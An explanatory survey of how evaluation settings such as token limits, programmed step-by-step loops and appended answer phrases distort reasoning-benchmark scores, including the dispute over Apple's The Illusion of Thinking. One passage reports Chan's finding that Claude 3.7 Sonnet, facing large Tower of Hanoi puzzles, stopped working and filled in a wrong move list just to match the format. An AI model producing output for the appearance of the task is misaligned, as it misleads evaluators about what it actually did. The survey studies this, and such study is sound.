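Qwen3.8-27B reached the token limit in 30 per cent of its replies, but only 35 of those replies contained no code. In many of the others, the model had already written a complete solution and was still checking it when the server cut the reply off. When Gao and colleagues raised the limit to 250,000 tokens, close to the model's maximum, its score rose by 3.2 points to 70.0 per cent. That is still 20 points below Fable 5, so the limit explains only a small part of the gap.

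Even at 250,000 tokens, 124 of the 500 replies reached the limit. In eight of them, the model became unstable and produced no code. One reply repeated the same phrase about letters of the alphabet 7,743 times. A higher limit would hardly have helped such a reply, and a person using the model would have the same problem. Counting the replies that reached the limit identifies which ones to check, but somebody has to read them to learn whether the model needed more tokens or had stopped making progress.

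### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about token limits concerns Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). The paper reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain size. Newspapers presented this as evidence that the models do not really reason. Critics replied that some of the answers the test asked for could not fit within the token limit and others did not exist.

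#### The puzzles and the collapse

Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
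- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In Blocks World, the player rebuilds stacks of blocks in a new order.

The models had to write out the complete list of moves. A simulator played through each list, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and between DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and its counterpart DeepSeek-V3. Each model gave 25 replies per puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The analysis covered only replies in the requested format, so unreadable answers did not count against the models.

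Accuracy fell to about zero in every puzzle once the puzzles were large enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks (31 moves) but failed with eight (255 moves). It failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although most replies were far below the token limit. The models failed at Tower of Hanoi at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

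#### Move lists that do not fit

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, drew more attention than any other reply. It estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a list of moves for n disks needs roughly 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. The table applies this estimate to the 64,000-token limit.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Fits in 64,000? |
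|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | yes, with about 23,000 left for reasoning |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | no |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | no |

The original paper included puzzles with more than 12 disks. No model could have solved these in the requested form, so a score of zero on them does not measure reasoning.

The token-limit objection does not explain the collapse itself, which began at around eight disks. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would make them hit the limit at six or seven disks and would explain the collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. In the revised comment, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. The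 comment quotes a Tower of Hanoi reply from someone else's replication in which the model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke and knew it was full of errors. That is a reason to check the comment's claims one by one, but the arithmetic in the table is correct.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, provides better evidence for early stopping. He repeated part of the experiment and reports in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) that, with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand. The model gave the correct algorithm and then a wrong list of moves in the requested format, without having reasoned about the moves. This would explain why the reasoning became shorter as the puzzles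 grew.

Listing the 511 moves for nine disks takes only about 5,000 tokens, so the limit did not force the model to give up. If the server hides the limit from the model, as Gao and colleagues describe, the model could not have been reacting to it either. It seems more likely that the model gave up because it had learned in training to avoid very long answers in general. In that case, the score of zero reflects both whether the model can carry out the moves and whether it will try.

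#### Where the first error falls

Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in an appendix to a revised version. They removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the first wrong move typically came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves with eight disks, and after about 100 of the 1,023 moves with ten. A token limit would cut a correct list short, but these lists went wrong long before reaching any limit.

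*BeyondBench* (2025) gave a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B with thinking turned off, the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 127 moves. At move 23 the model put a disk on top of a smaller one. It continued making illegal moves, and at move 63 it output that all the disks had arrived. Such a reply would end with an end-of-sequence token, so a higher token limit could not change its grade.

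Early errors rule out a cut-off but not the behaviour that Chan saw, because a model that stops working on the puzzle and fills in a list just to match the format will also make errors early.

Small errors could also add up over a long list. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it writes T tokens without a mistake with probability pᵀ. For 10,000 tokens and p = 0.9999, that probability is only 37 per cent. Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this idea by running DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and it still failed at eight disks. With sampling it did slightly better, solving 18.2 per cent at eight disks and none at nine.

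A constant error rate per move also fits the figures poorly. At such a rate, a model that solves the 31-move puzzle 97 per cent of the time should solve the 255-move puzzle about 78 per cent of the time (0.97 raised to the power 255/31). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near-perfect on the first and near zero on the second, so accumulated errors alone don't explain the drop.

#### River crossings with no solution

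In the original paper, the boat held three people in puzzles with four or more pairs. Lawsen and Chan both pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with this boat for six or more pairs, so the models had received zeros on unsolvable puzzles. A reader of Chan's post suggested that the experimenters might have used a bigger boat for six or more pairs, since one passage in the appendix could be read that way, but the main text gave the capacity as three.

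The revised version drops River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say that these sizes require a boat that holds four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. They add that the main finding stands because the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

#### A program in place of a list

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact figures and says the budget did not allow enough trials for a proper statistical test.

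The result shows that asking for a list of 32,767 moves is a poor way to test whether a model knows the method, but not that the model could carry the method out. Many textbooks contain programs for Tower of Hanoi, and Shojaee and colleagues object that a model may reproduce one from its training data. They want to measure whether a model can follow a long procedure step by step, and they compare writing code to using a calculator in an exam on integration by hand. Chan replies that a person faced with 1,023 moves would also write a script, and that recognising when to do so is part of intelligence. The two sides disagree about which ability counts as reasoning, so changing the token limit would not resolve their dispute.

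#### The re-run with Gemini

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) retested both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they removed the need for a long answer. The model received the current position, wrote a small, fixed number of moves, and then received the new position in a fresh request. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, it still failed consistently from about eight disks up. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks up, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

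This is the strongest evidence that output length was not the whole problem. The test is imperfect, though, because the short requests change the task. A model that starts in the middle of the game has to use the position to work out how far along the solution it is, while a model that writes the full list can continue a pattern.

When given only solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that the models in Apple's test had failed to solve. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

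The puzzle with 100 pairs is easy when the boat holds four people. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across without separating anyone from their agent. The model's success still shows that it could write a correct list of 197 moves, nearly as long as the list for eight disks, so length alone did not make it fail there.

#### What survived

The collapse at 13 or more disks and at six or more pairs was an artefact of the test, and Shojaee and colleagues have withdrawn those results. The failure at three pairs was real for the models they tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not fail there.

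Token limits don't explain the Tower of Hanoi failures at around eight to ten disks. The move lists fit easily, the errors come early, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found the same threshold with short answers. We don't know how much of the failure reflects inability and how much reflects a tendency to avoid writing out hundreds of moves, and the answer may differ between models. Token limits also don't explain the failure in Checker Jumping, which began at four checkers of each colour, where the solution takes only 24 moves.

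Blocks World is less clear. The simulator accepted any valid solution, but Lawsen noted that the prompt asked for the shortest one, which is much harder to find. The prompt in the revised paper no longer contains that request. All the models in the dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so these results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Choosing a limit

The safest way to choose a limit is to measure how long the model's answers are. Verma recommends the following procedure:

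1. Set aside a sample of questions for calibration, and run the model on it under a series of rising limits.
2. For each limit, record the accuracy, the share of replies cut off, the stop reasons and the spread of reply lengths.
3. Decide how far below the flat part of the accuracy curve a score may lie. Take the smallest limit that meets this tolerance and leaves almost no replies cut off.
4. Confirm the choice on a different sample.

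In Verma's second sweep, a 512-token limit gave a score 1.29 points below the plateau. An evaluator who can tolerate a two-point loss could use that limit. A tolerance of one point would require a higher limit, and the next one Verma tested was 1,024. Either choice would apply only to that model, task, prompt and reasoning mode.

One run at the highest token limit can often replace a series of runs at different limits. For the single-call runs of Qwen3.8-27B, Gao and colleagues generated replies only at a limit of 250,000 tokens. To get the score at 128,000, they cut each stored reply to that length and graded the shortened replies. This works because the model generates its reply without information about the limit. The evaluator has to count tokens with the model's own tokenizer and include the reasoning block. The method only gives scores for limits lower than the one used in the run.

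Raising the token limit usually adds little cost, because a model that ends its own replies doesn't use the extra tokens. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average reply grew from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens. Costs can rise more for models that keep generating text. For Qwen3.8-27B, raising the limit from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens increased the cost of one pass over the 100 problems from $18.95 to $26.95.

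When a test compares several models, the token limit has to suit the one that writes the longest replies. On the LiveCodeBench problems, a limit of 16,000 tokens would be about five times GPT-5.6-Luna's average reply but only about a fifth of Qwen3.8-27B's. If the limit were calibrated on Luna alone, it would seem ample but would cut off most of Qwen's longer solutions.

For some models, the share of replies cut off never approaches zero, even as the token limit rises. If accuracy has stopped rising and the longest replies repeat themselves, more tokens will not help, and the evaluator can fix the limit at that point and publish the number of cut-offs with the score. The evaluator decides separately whether to count those replies as failures. If accuracy is still rising at the highest limit that the model or the budget allows, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do with a higher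 limit.

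## Reasoning produced line by line in a programmed template

Some test programs deliberately stop the model after each line of reasoning. The program then writes a label for the next step, asks for another line, and requests the answer after a fixed number of lines. The program therefore decides how many steps there are, how long each one may be, and when the answer comes, even though the result looks like a numbered argument that the model composed.

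### The loop

```
text = question + newline
for k = 1 to K:
    text = text + "Step k: "
    line = model(text, stop = newline)
    text = text + line + newline
text = text + "Answer: "
answer = model(text, stop = newline)
grade(answer)
```

The evaluator sets the number of steps, K, in advance and uses the same value for every question. Each call ends at the first line break, because the newline is the stop sequence. The program then puts the line break back, adds the next label and calls the model again with the longer text, so one question takes K + 1 calls.

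This code doesn't check whether the model has finished. Each call usually ends at a stop sequence and logs that as the stop reason, so a complete solution looks the same in the log as one that the program stopped partway through.

### The notebook problem with two steps and with three

Suppose the model writes the same lines for the notebook problem as before: an opening phrase, the price of the notebooks, then the total. With K = 2, the program produces this transcript:

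```
Step 1: Let's break this down:
Step 2: Notebooks: 4 × 2.75 = 11.00
Answer: 11.00
```

With K = 3, it produces this one:

```
Step 1: Let's break this down:
Step 2: Notebooks: 4 × 2.75 = 11.00
Step 3: Total: 11.00 + 1.50 = 12.50
Answer: 12.50
```

The model and the question are the same, but the score changes from 0 to 1. The opening phrase used up one of the two steps, and the program prompted for the answer before the model had added the pen.

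The example assumes that the model continues "Answer:" with the last number it wrote. It could instead add the pen's price without writing the sum down. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) measured how often small models manage this. Liu took GSM8K problems that three small models had solved, cut each solution just before the right answer first appeared, and had the model state its answer immediately. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 39.9 per cent of cases, Llama-3.2-1B in 18.3 and Gemma-2-2B in 5.8. Given the complete solution, Qwen and Llama were right almost every time. Gemma still reached only about 60 per cent, so part of its loss came from the way the test presented the solution.

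Many of the errors occur because the models copy the last number in their reasoning. When the three models wrote freely, their final answer matched that number in 96 to 97 per cent of cases. Liu also added a subtotal from an earlier step to the end of a complete, correct solution. Qwen gave the subtotal as its answer 86 per cent of the time and Llama 25 per cent. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were less likely to copy a wrong last number.

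Setting K too high is therefore also risky. With five steps, the model would state the answer in the fourth line and still have to write a fifth. It might check its work with "12.50 − 1.50 = 11.00", which is correct but puts the wrong number last.

No single K suits a whole benchmark, because some problems need more steps than others. If a model always uses its first line for an opening phrase and then does one calculation per line, K = 3 leaves room for two calculations, and the model can't finish any problem that needs more.

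### What the loop imposes

A line break ends a thought even when the model uses it only for layout, such as listing the known quantities or setting an equation on its own line. A model that writes "4 × 2.75 + 1.50 = 12.50" on its first line would pass the notebook test with K = 1, while one that spreads the same arithmetic over three lines would need K = 3.

The model cannot finish early either. If it produces an end-of-sequence token after its answer, the program treats this as the end of a line and writes the next label. The program stores whatever the model returns, so empty lines and repetitions of the previous line count as steps.

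The labels also change what the model writes. Jin, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Well, Keep Thinking*, tested a single insertion with Llama-3.1-8B. The first time that the end-of-sequence token ranked among the two likeliest next tokens, their software put a word or phrase of its own into the reply, and the model continued from there. On MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy depended heavily on the wording:

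| Inserted text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 15.6% |
| "Keep reasoning." | 12.2% |
| "Wait" | 21.1% |
| "Step" | 44.4% |
| "Well" | 50.6% |

The insertion helped mainly because this model often stopped before writing anything. On GSM8K, 58 per cent of its wrong answers were empty. A line-by-line loop might raise such a model's score, since the next label gives it another chance to start. However, when the prompt already asked the model to think step by step, inserting "Well" lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 48.9 to 34.3 per cent.

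Every line the program stores, right or wrong, becomes part of the next prompt. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises tests in which models kept a running sum over many turns. Errors in the history caused further errors in Qwen3 models of every size from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but switching on thinking mode removed the effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), hiding all but the most recent turns also helped Gemma3 12B keep going for longer. This works only if later steps don't need the hidden ones, which rules it out for most word problems.

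In ordinary generation, a model also cannot delete what it has written, but it can add "Wait, I left out the pen" and take as many lines as it needs to correct the mistake. In the loop, it can do this only while steps remain. Thinking mode does not help if the newline stop also applies to the reasoning block, as it did for Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench.

### Reading the transcript

In the two-step transcript, the program wrote the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Answer", and the model received them in the same text as its own lines. Someone who saw only this transcript would probably conclude that the model forgot the pen. The labels encourage this reading because they suggest a plan with two parts and a conclusion, but the model made no such plan.

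Each line shows what the model writes after the text above it, so "Notebooks: 4 × 2.75 = 11.00" is fair evidence that the model can do that multiplication. But the evaluator chooses the number of steps and where the reasoning ends, so neither is evidence about the model. A repeated fifth step may mean only that the model had nothing left to add.

A usable log therefore shows which characters came from the program and which from the model, and includes the stop reason for each call. To find out whether the model would have added the pen, the evaluator has to run the model again, with a larger K or in one uninterrupted call, and compare the answers.

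### From "Reasoning:" lines to ReAct

Prompts used labels such as "Reasoning:" before programs generated reasoning line by line in a loop. In the blog post *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, Cantino asked GPT-3 whether certain products would sell well to startups. Given a few labelled examples and then a legal compliance tool, the model preferred "Yes" to "No" by 53 to 42 per cent. Cantino thought this was wrong, added a line beginning "Reasoning:" to every example, and ended the prompt with the same label. The model wrote that startups are small and have no legal department, and then preferred "No" by 88 to 10 per cent. The post has only two such demonstrations. No loop was needed because the model wrote the reason and the conclusion in a single completion.

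Least-to-most prompting split the work across several calls. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first had the model break a problem into simpler questions. The program then asked the model these questions one at a time, added each answer to the prompt before the next question, and took the last response as the solution. The model's breakdown determined the number of steps, so longer problems got more steps.

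Least-to-most prompting helped most when problems were longer than the worked examples. On a task that required joining the last letters of a list of words, it scored 94.0 per cent with four words, compared with 84.2 for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. With twelve words, the scores were 74.0 and 31.8. On GSM8K, where Zhou and colleagues put the breakdown and the solution into a single call, the gain was only 1.4 points overall, but 6.2 points on problems that needed at least five steps.

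Self-ask applies a similar idea to factual questions. The model writes and answers follow-up questions before answering the main one. Press and colleagues proposed the method in 2022, having found that GPT-3 models often failed a two-part question even when they could answer both parts separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the same problem in newer models.

The fixed number of steps appears in Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*. Each step of their method makes two separate uses of the model:

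1. The model scores the facts in the problem, and the program selects the likeliest ones.
2. The model receives only these facts, without the question, and writes a conclusion. The program keeps the first sentence and adds it to the known facts.

The last conclusion becomes the answer after a set number of rounds, so the model does not control the length of the argument. Creswell and colleagues left the question of when to stop to future work. They controlled the process this tightly so that each conclusion would depend on the facts shown for it and not on a guess at the answer. Across ten logic tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model using the method scored almost three times its plain score and almost twice its chain-of-thought score.

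*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined reasoning with tools. The model writes a thought and an action, such as a Wikipedia search. Generation stops before the word "Observation", the program runs the search and pastes in the result, and the model writes its next thought. The model can finish at any time with a special action that contains its answer. Otherwise the run ends after seven steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, or after five on FEVER, a fact-checking test.

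Among the runs that ended with a correct answer, only 0.84 per cent on HotpotQA and 1.33 per cent on FEVER used all the steps allowed. This suggests the caps were high enough, much like a token limit that almost no reply reaches. When a run hit the cap without an answer, one variant took a majority vote over 21 ordinary chains of thought instead of forcing an answer from the unfinished search.

The structure still had a drawback. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs for each method. Reasoning errors, which included getting stuck in repeated thoughts and actions, made up 47 per cent of failures with ReAct and 16 per cent with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers attributed the difference to the rigid alternation of thought, action and observation. The two methods failed about equally often, so reasoning errors affected roughly 34 per cent of all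 questions with ReAct and 11 per cent with chain-of-thought. ReAct made up for this by inventing far fewer facts. The samples are small, though, and the two methods differ in their access to Wikipedia as well as in their layout.

A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), pointed out that ReAct's prompts for a simulated household place the thinking steps inconsistently. The worked examples in those prompts also always come from the same class of task as the test question, and the critique found no explanation for this choice.

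### Stops that protect a tool call

In October 2022, Riley Goodside published a GPT-3 prompt that let the model use Python for arithmetic. The model wrote a command, a person ran it, and the output went back into the prompt. *You are GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) explained that the prompt used "Out[", the string that introduces results in interactive Python, as a stop sequence. Without that stop sequence, GPT-3 would have invented the output.

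ReAct's stop before "Observation" does the same job, and a newline after a thought does not:

| Stop | What the program adds next | What happens without the stop |
|---|---|---|
| "Out[" | the real output of a command | the model invents the output |
| "Observation" | a real search result | the model invents the result |
| newline after "Step k:" | another label | the model continues reasoning |

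To decide whether a stop is needed, an evaluator can check whether the program adds information there that the model could not have produced. If the program adds only a label, the evaluator can usually remove the stop and let the model write the whole solution in one call.

Many programs contain both kinds. *The Art of Prompt Design*, by Sam1320 and slundberg, gives a working ReAct loop for Guidance, a library that controls what a model generates. The program writes "Thought 1:", takes one line from the model, and then makes the model choose a tool. The program has to pause for the tool, but a thought could safely run over several lines.

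The same program ends the loop after ten rounds, or as soon as a thought contains the words "final answer". It then writes "Final Answer:" itself and takes the model's next line as the answer. In the prompt's worked example, the model writes "I now know the final answer" when it is done. But a thought such as "I need one more search before I can give the final answer" contains the same words, so the program would end the loop before the model could run that search.

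### Step counts and boundaries in recent studies

Recent work mostly lets the model write the whole solution and splits it into steps afterwards. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) tells models to begin with "Step 1:", keep each step on a single line and finish with "The final answer is". Software finds the steps by their labels. The model can use as many steps as it needs, but it still has to follow a rigid layout, and Gemma-3-4B got an extra worked example to improve its compliance.

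Researchers do not agree on what a step is. *TRACES* (2026) lists several methods, including splitting by sentence, by paragraph, at special markers, or with a second model. The choice can greatly change the step count. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) told models to put each step on its own line but split the text at blank lines. Solutions from a Mistral model had a median of 2 steps under this rule and 8 when split at every newline. For another model, the medians were 7 and 25. The study's rule excluded 0 to 14 per cent of solutions, depending on the model, largely because they seemed to have too few steps.

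Judging by these medians, a newline loop with K = 5 would have cut off at least half of the solutions from either model, unless the labels had made the models write more compactly.

Step length affects grading too. *StepMathAgent* (2025) had a model grade mathematical solutions after splitting them into roughly 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 steps. As the number of steps rose, the grades first moved closer to human grades and then further away. In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026), a large model scored a smaller model's steps by the probability it assigned to them. Longer steps scored higher even after a correction for length, so picking the highest-scoring step would have favoured long ones.

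None of these comparisons directly shows how accuracy changes as a loop allows more steps. The closest figures come from *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026). Garcia had two Qwen2.5 models solve 200 GSM8K problems, interrupting them after each step to ask for an immediate answer. In a separate test on 100 problems, Garcia supplied the opening steps of a correct solution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

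| Interrupted after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion model, own steps | 1.5 | 2 | 14 | 27 | 24 | 56 |
| 7-billion model, own steps | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 49 |
| Correct steps supplied | 2 | 5 | 27 | 53 | 77 | 99 |

Even after four steps of their own, the models reached less than half their full accuracy. A loop with K = 4 might do somewhat better, because the labels could prompt shorter solutions. Still, the figures suggest that these models needed the later steps to find the answer and had not already determined it at the start.

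### *The Last Word Often Wins*

Garcia mainly studies what happens once an answer is already in the text. To test which reasoning steps matter, researchers often give a model a question and a written solution, replace part of the solution with errors, ask for the final answer, and measure the loss of accuracy. If errors in the last third reduce accuracy the most, that third seems to contain the decisive reasoning.

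GSM8K solutions usually end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24", so corrupting the last third of a solution usually corrupts the stated answer too. Qwen2.5-3B scored 97 per cent with intact solutions. Errors in the first or middle third barely changed the score, but errors in the last third lowered it to 21 per cent.

Garcia then removed the answer statement, kept all the reasoning, and repeated the test on 300 problems. Errors in the last third now lowered accuracy from 96 to 92 per cent, a loss of 4 points compared with 76 before. Errors in the middle third did slightly more damage, at 6 points. No part of the solution was dominant in this version, whereas results from the original solutions would have suggested that the last steps matter most.

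A separate test varied the reasoning and the answer line independently. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 100% | 100% |
| wrong | correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| correct | wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

A correct answer line almost completely made up for wrong reasoning. Correct reasoning made up for a wrong answer line much less often.

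#### Wrong answers after correct reasoning

The most striking results come from solutions with correct reasoning and a wrong final statement. Garcia worded the wrong answer plainly in some tests and more strongly in others, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

| Model | Wording | Correct | Gave the stated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | stronger | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | stronger | 2% | 98% |
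| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | plain | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | plain | 41% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | stronger | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | stronger | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | plain | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | plain | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | plain | 94% | 1% |

Accuracy fell to 2 per cent or less in three 7-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5-7B fell that far only with the stronger wording; with the plain wording it still answered 41 per cent correctly. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the effect had practically disappeared at 32 billion parameters. Garcia did not test the large commercial models.

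One of the 100-per-cent figures depends on the rule for extracting answers. Qwen2.5-7B often wrote a minus sign before its answer, giving −260 where the text stated 260, and Garcia counted this as following the stated answer. Requiring an exact match would reduce the share from 100 to 30 per cent, but the number of correct answers would still be zero.

The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a "Context:" line before the question, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in 94 per cent of cases and repeated the wrong answer in 2 per cent. Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong final statement in 69 per cent of cases even when the reasoning before it was the model's own. A line-by-line loop creates the same situation, because the program feeds the model its own earlier lines and prompts it for an answer. If a surplus step ends in a wrong statement, a small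 model may well repeat it, however good the earlier steps were.

#### A formatting artefact in the test itself

The wording that replaced the answer line also affected accuracy. Garcia first replaced the line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen2.5-7B then put a minus sign before 94 of 100 answers, and its accuracy fell to 6 per cent. A more neutral sentence, "The calculation above gives the result.", raised accuracy to 27 per cent, still below the 61 per cent with the answer line in place.

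For that model, the comparison across all problems therefore mixes several effects. Garcia also looked at the 76 problems that the model solved both with and without the answer line. On these, errors in the last third lowered the score by 97 points with the line and 10.5 without it. The 3-billion model showed the same pattern, but the 76 problems are a selected group, and the 19-fold figure applies only to the smaller model.

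#### The three controls

Garcia proposes three controls for any study that corrupts reasoning steps:

1. Ask the model the question without any solution. If the solution doesn't improve accuracy significantly, the model may be ignoring it, and corrupting it reveals nothing.
2. Record where each solution states its final answer, and report it if this is always the same place.
3. Corrupt the beginning, the middle and the end separately, and publish all three results.

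Garcia recommends repeating the whole test without the answer statement if the answer always comes last. If a different part then turns out to be the most sensitive, the first result reflected the answer's position.

The second control also applies directly to programmed templates. An evaluator can search the stored steps for lines that already state an answer and check whether the graded answer just repeats the last one. If it does, the evaluator can change K by one and generate again to see how many answers depend on where the program stopped.

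## Answers forced at a point the evaluator chooses

Evaluators using the line-by-line loop request an answer after a fixed number of steps. Others interrupt free-form reasoning, or request an answer before the model has reasoned at all. To do this, they append a phrase that prompts for the answer, insert the marker that closes a reasoning block, or skip generation and compare the probabilities of the option letters at one position. These methods save tokens and put the answer where software can easily find it. But evaluators who use them assume that the model is ready to answer at the chosen point, which is often false.

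### An appended answer phrase

Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, introduced the appended phrase as part of a method for getting a model to reason without worked examples. The software calls the model twice:

1. It sends the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning.
2. It sends the question and the reasoning again, with an answer phrase at the end, and the model completes the sentence.

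For a multiple-choice question, the phrase is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and for arithmetic it is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The second call is unnecessary when the prompt includes worked examples, because they already show the model how to present its answer.

"Therefore" makes sense only if the reasoning before it is complete. It usually is when the model ended the reasoning itself, but may not be when a token limit cut it off or the evaluator appended the phrase partway through to save tokens. In the notebook problem, the phrase might follow "Notebooks: 4 × 2.75 = 11.00", and the model would then have to add the pen's price without writing the step down. Small models often repeat the last number instead, as the tests in the previous section showed.

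#### Forced and free answers from the same text

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, measured how often forcing misses an answer that the model would otherwise have reached. They tested Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, each with thinking on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Their main benchmark was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. For each problem, they did the following:

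1. They had the model write a full solution and cut it at nine points, from 10 to 90 per cent of its length.
2. At each cut, they appended "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box, and let the model write up to 64 tokens.
3. From the same cut, they also let the model continue freely eight times.

At the 10 per cent cut, Qwen3-32B with thinking on reached the right answer in at least six of the eight free continuations on 70 per cent of the problems, but the forced answer was right on only 34 per cent.

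Wang and Zhu found 208 problems that the model could finish but got wrong when forced to answer. They write in their abstract that forcing failed on 42 per cent of the recoverable problems, but 208 is 42 per cent of all 500 problems. Forcing failed on about three in five of the roughly 350 recoverable ones.

The gap shrank as the model wrote more of its solution. The table shows by how many percentage points free continuation beat forcing.

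| Model | 10% cut | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 54 | 44 | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 51 | 40 | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 41 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70 | 55 | 38 | 12 | 6 |

The first gap for Qwen3-32B with thinking is closer to 40 points in other tables in the paper, so its exact size is uncertain, but the decline is clear for every model.

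Wang and Zhu also give the gap a mathematical interpretation. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any event. Giving the right answer, a*, is one such event, so

P_free(a*) − P_forced(a*) ≤ d_TV(P_free, P_forced)

A gap of 54 points therefore means that the appended phrase shifted the distribution of answers by at least 0.54. The inequality holds for any two ways of obtaining an answer, so it puts a lower bound on how much the phrase changed the output but doesn't explain why.

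#### What the model wrote when forced

The 208 misses fell into three classes:

- Premature terminations made up 59 per cent. In these cases the model wrote at most two characters, typically a single number or symbol.
- Intermediate values, such as a partial sum, made up 30 per cent.
- Near misses, with the wrong sign or off by one, made up 11 per cent.

One problem asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight free continuations were right, but the forced answer was 50. Another problem defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), which is 256. The forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications of f.

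Both of these wrong answers are also no more than two characters long, although Wang and Zhu present them as a dropped sign and an intermediate value. Length alone therefore can't separate the first class from the other two. The 59 per cent of wrong answers that were very short may include many intermediate values.

The wording of the phrase used to force an answer also mattered. In a test of five phrases on 100 problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy ranged from 5 to 41 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when the model continued freely. All five phrases lowered accuracy, so one badly chosen phrase can't explain the whole gap. But an evaluator who tried only the worst phrase would have measured a loss of 75 percentage points, nearly twice the 39 points measured with the best.

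#### Whether the model already had the answer

The experiments don't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that models know the answer before they can say it, because a model can work the answer out during a free continuation. From the 10 per cent cut, Qwen3-32B's continuations averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 remaining in the original solutions.

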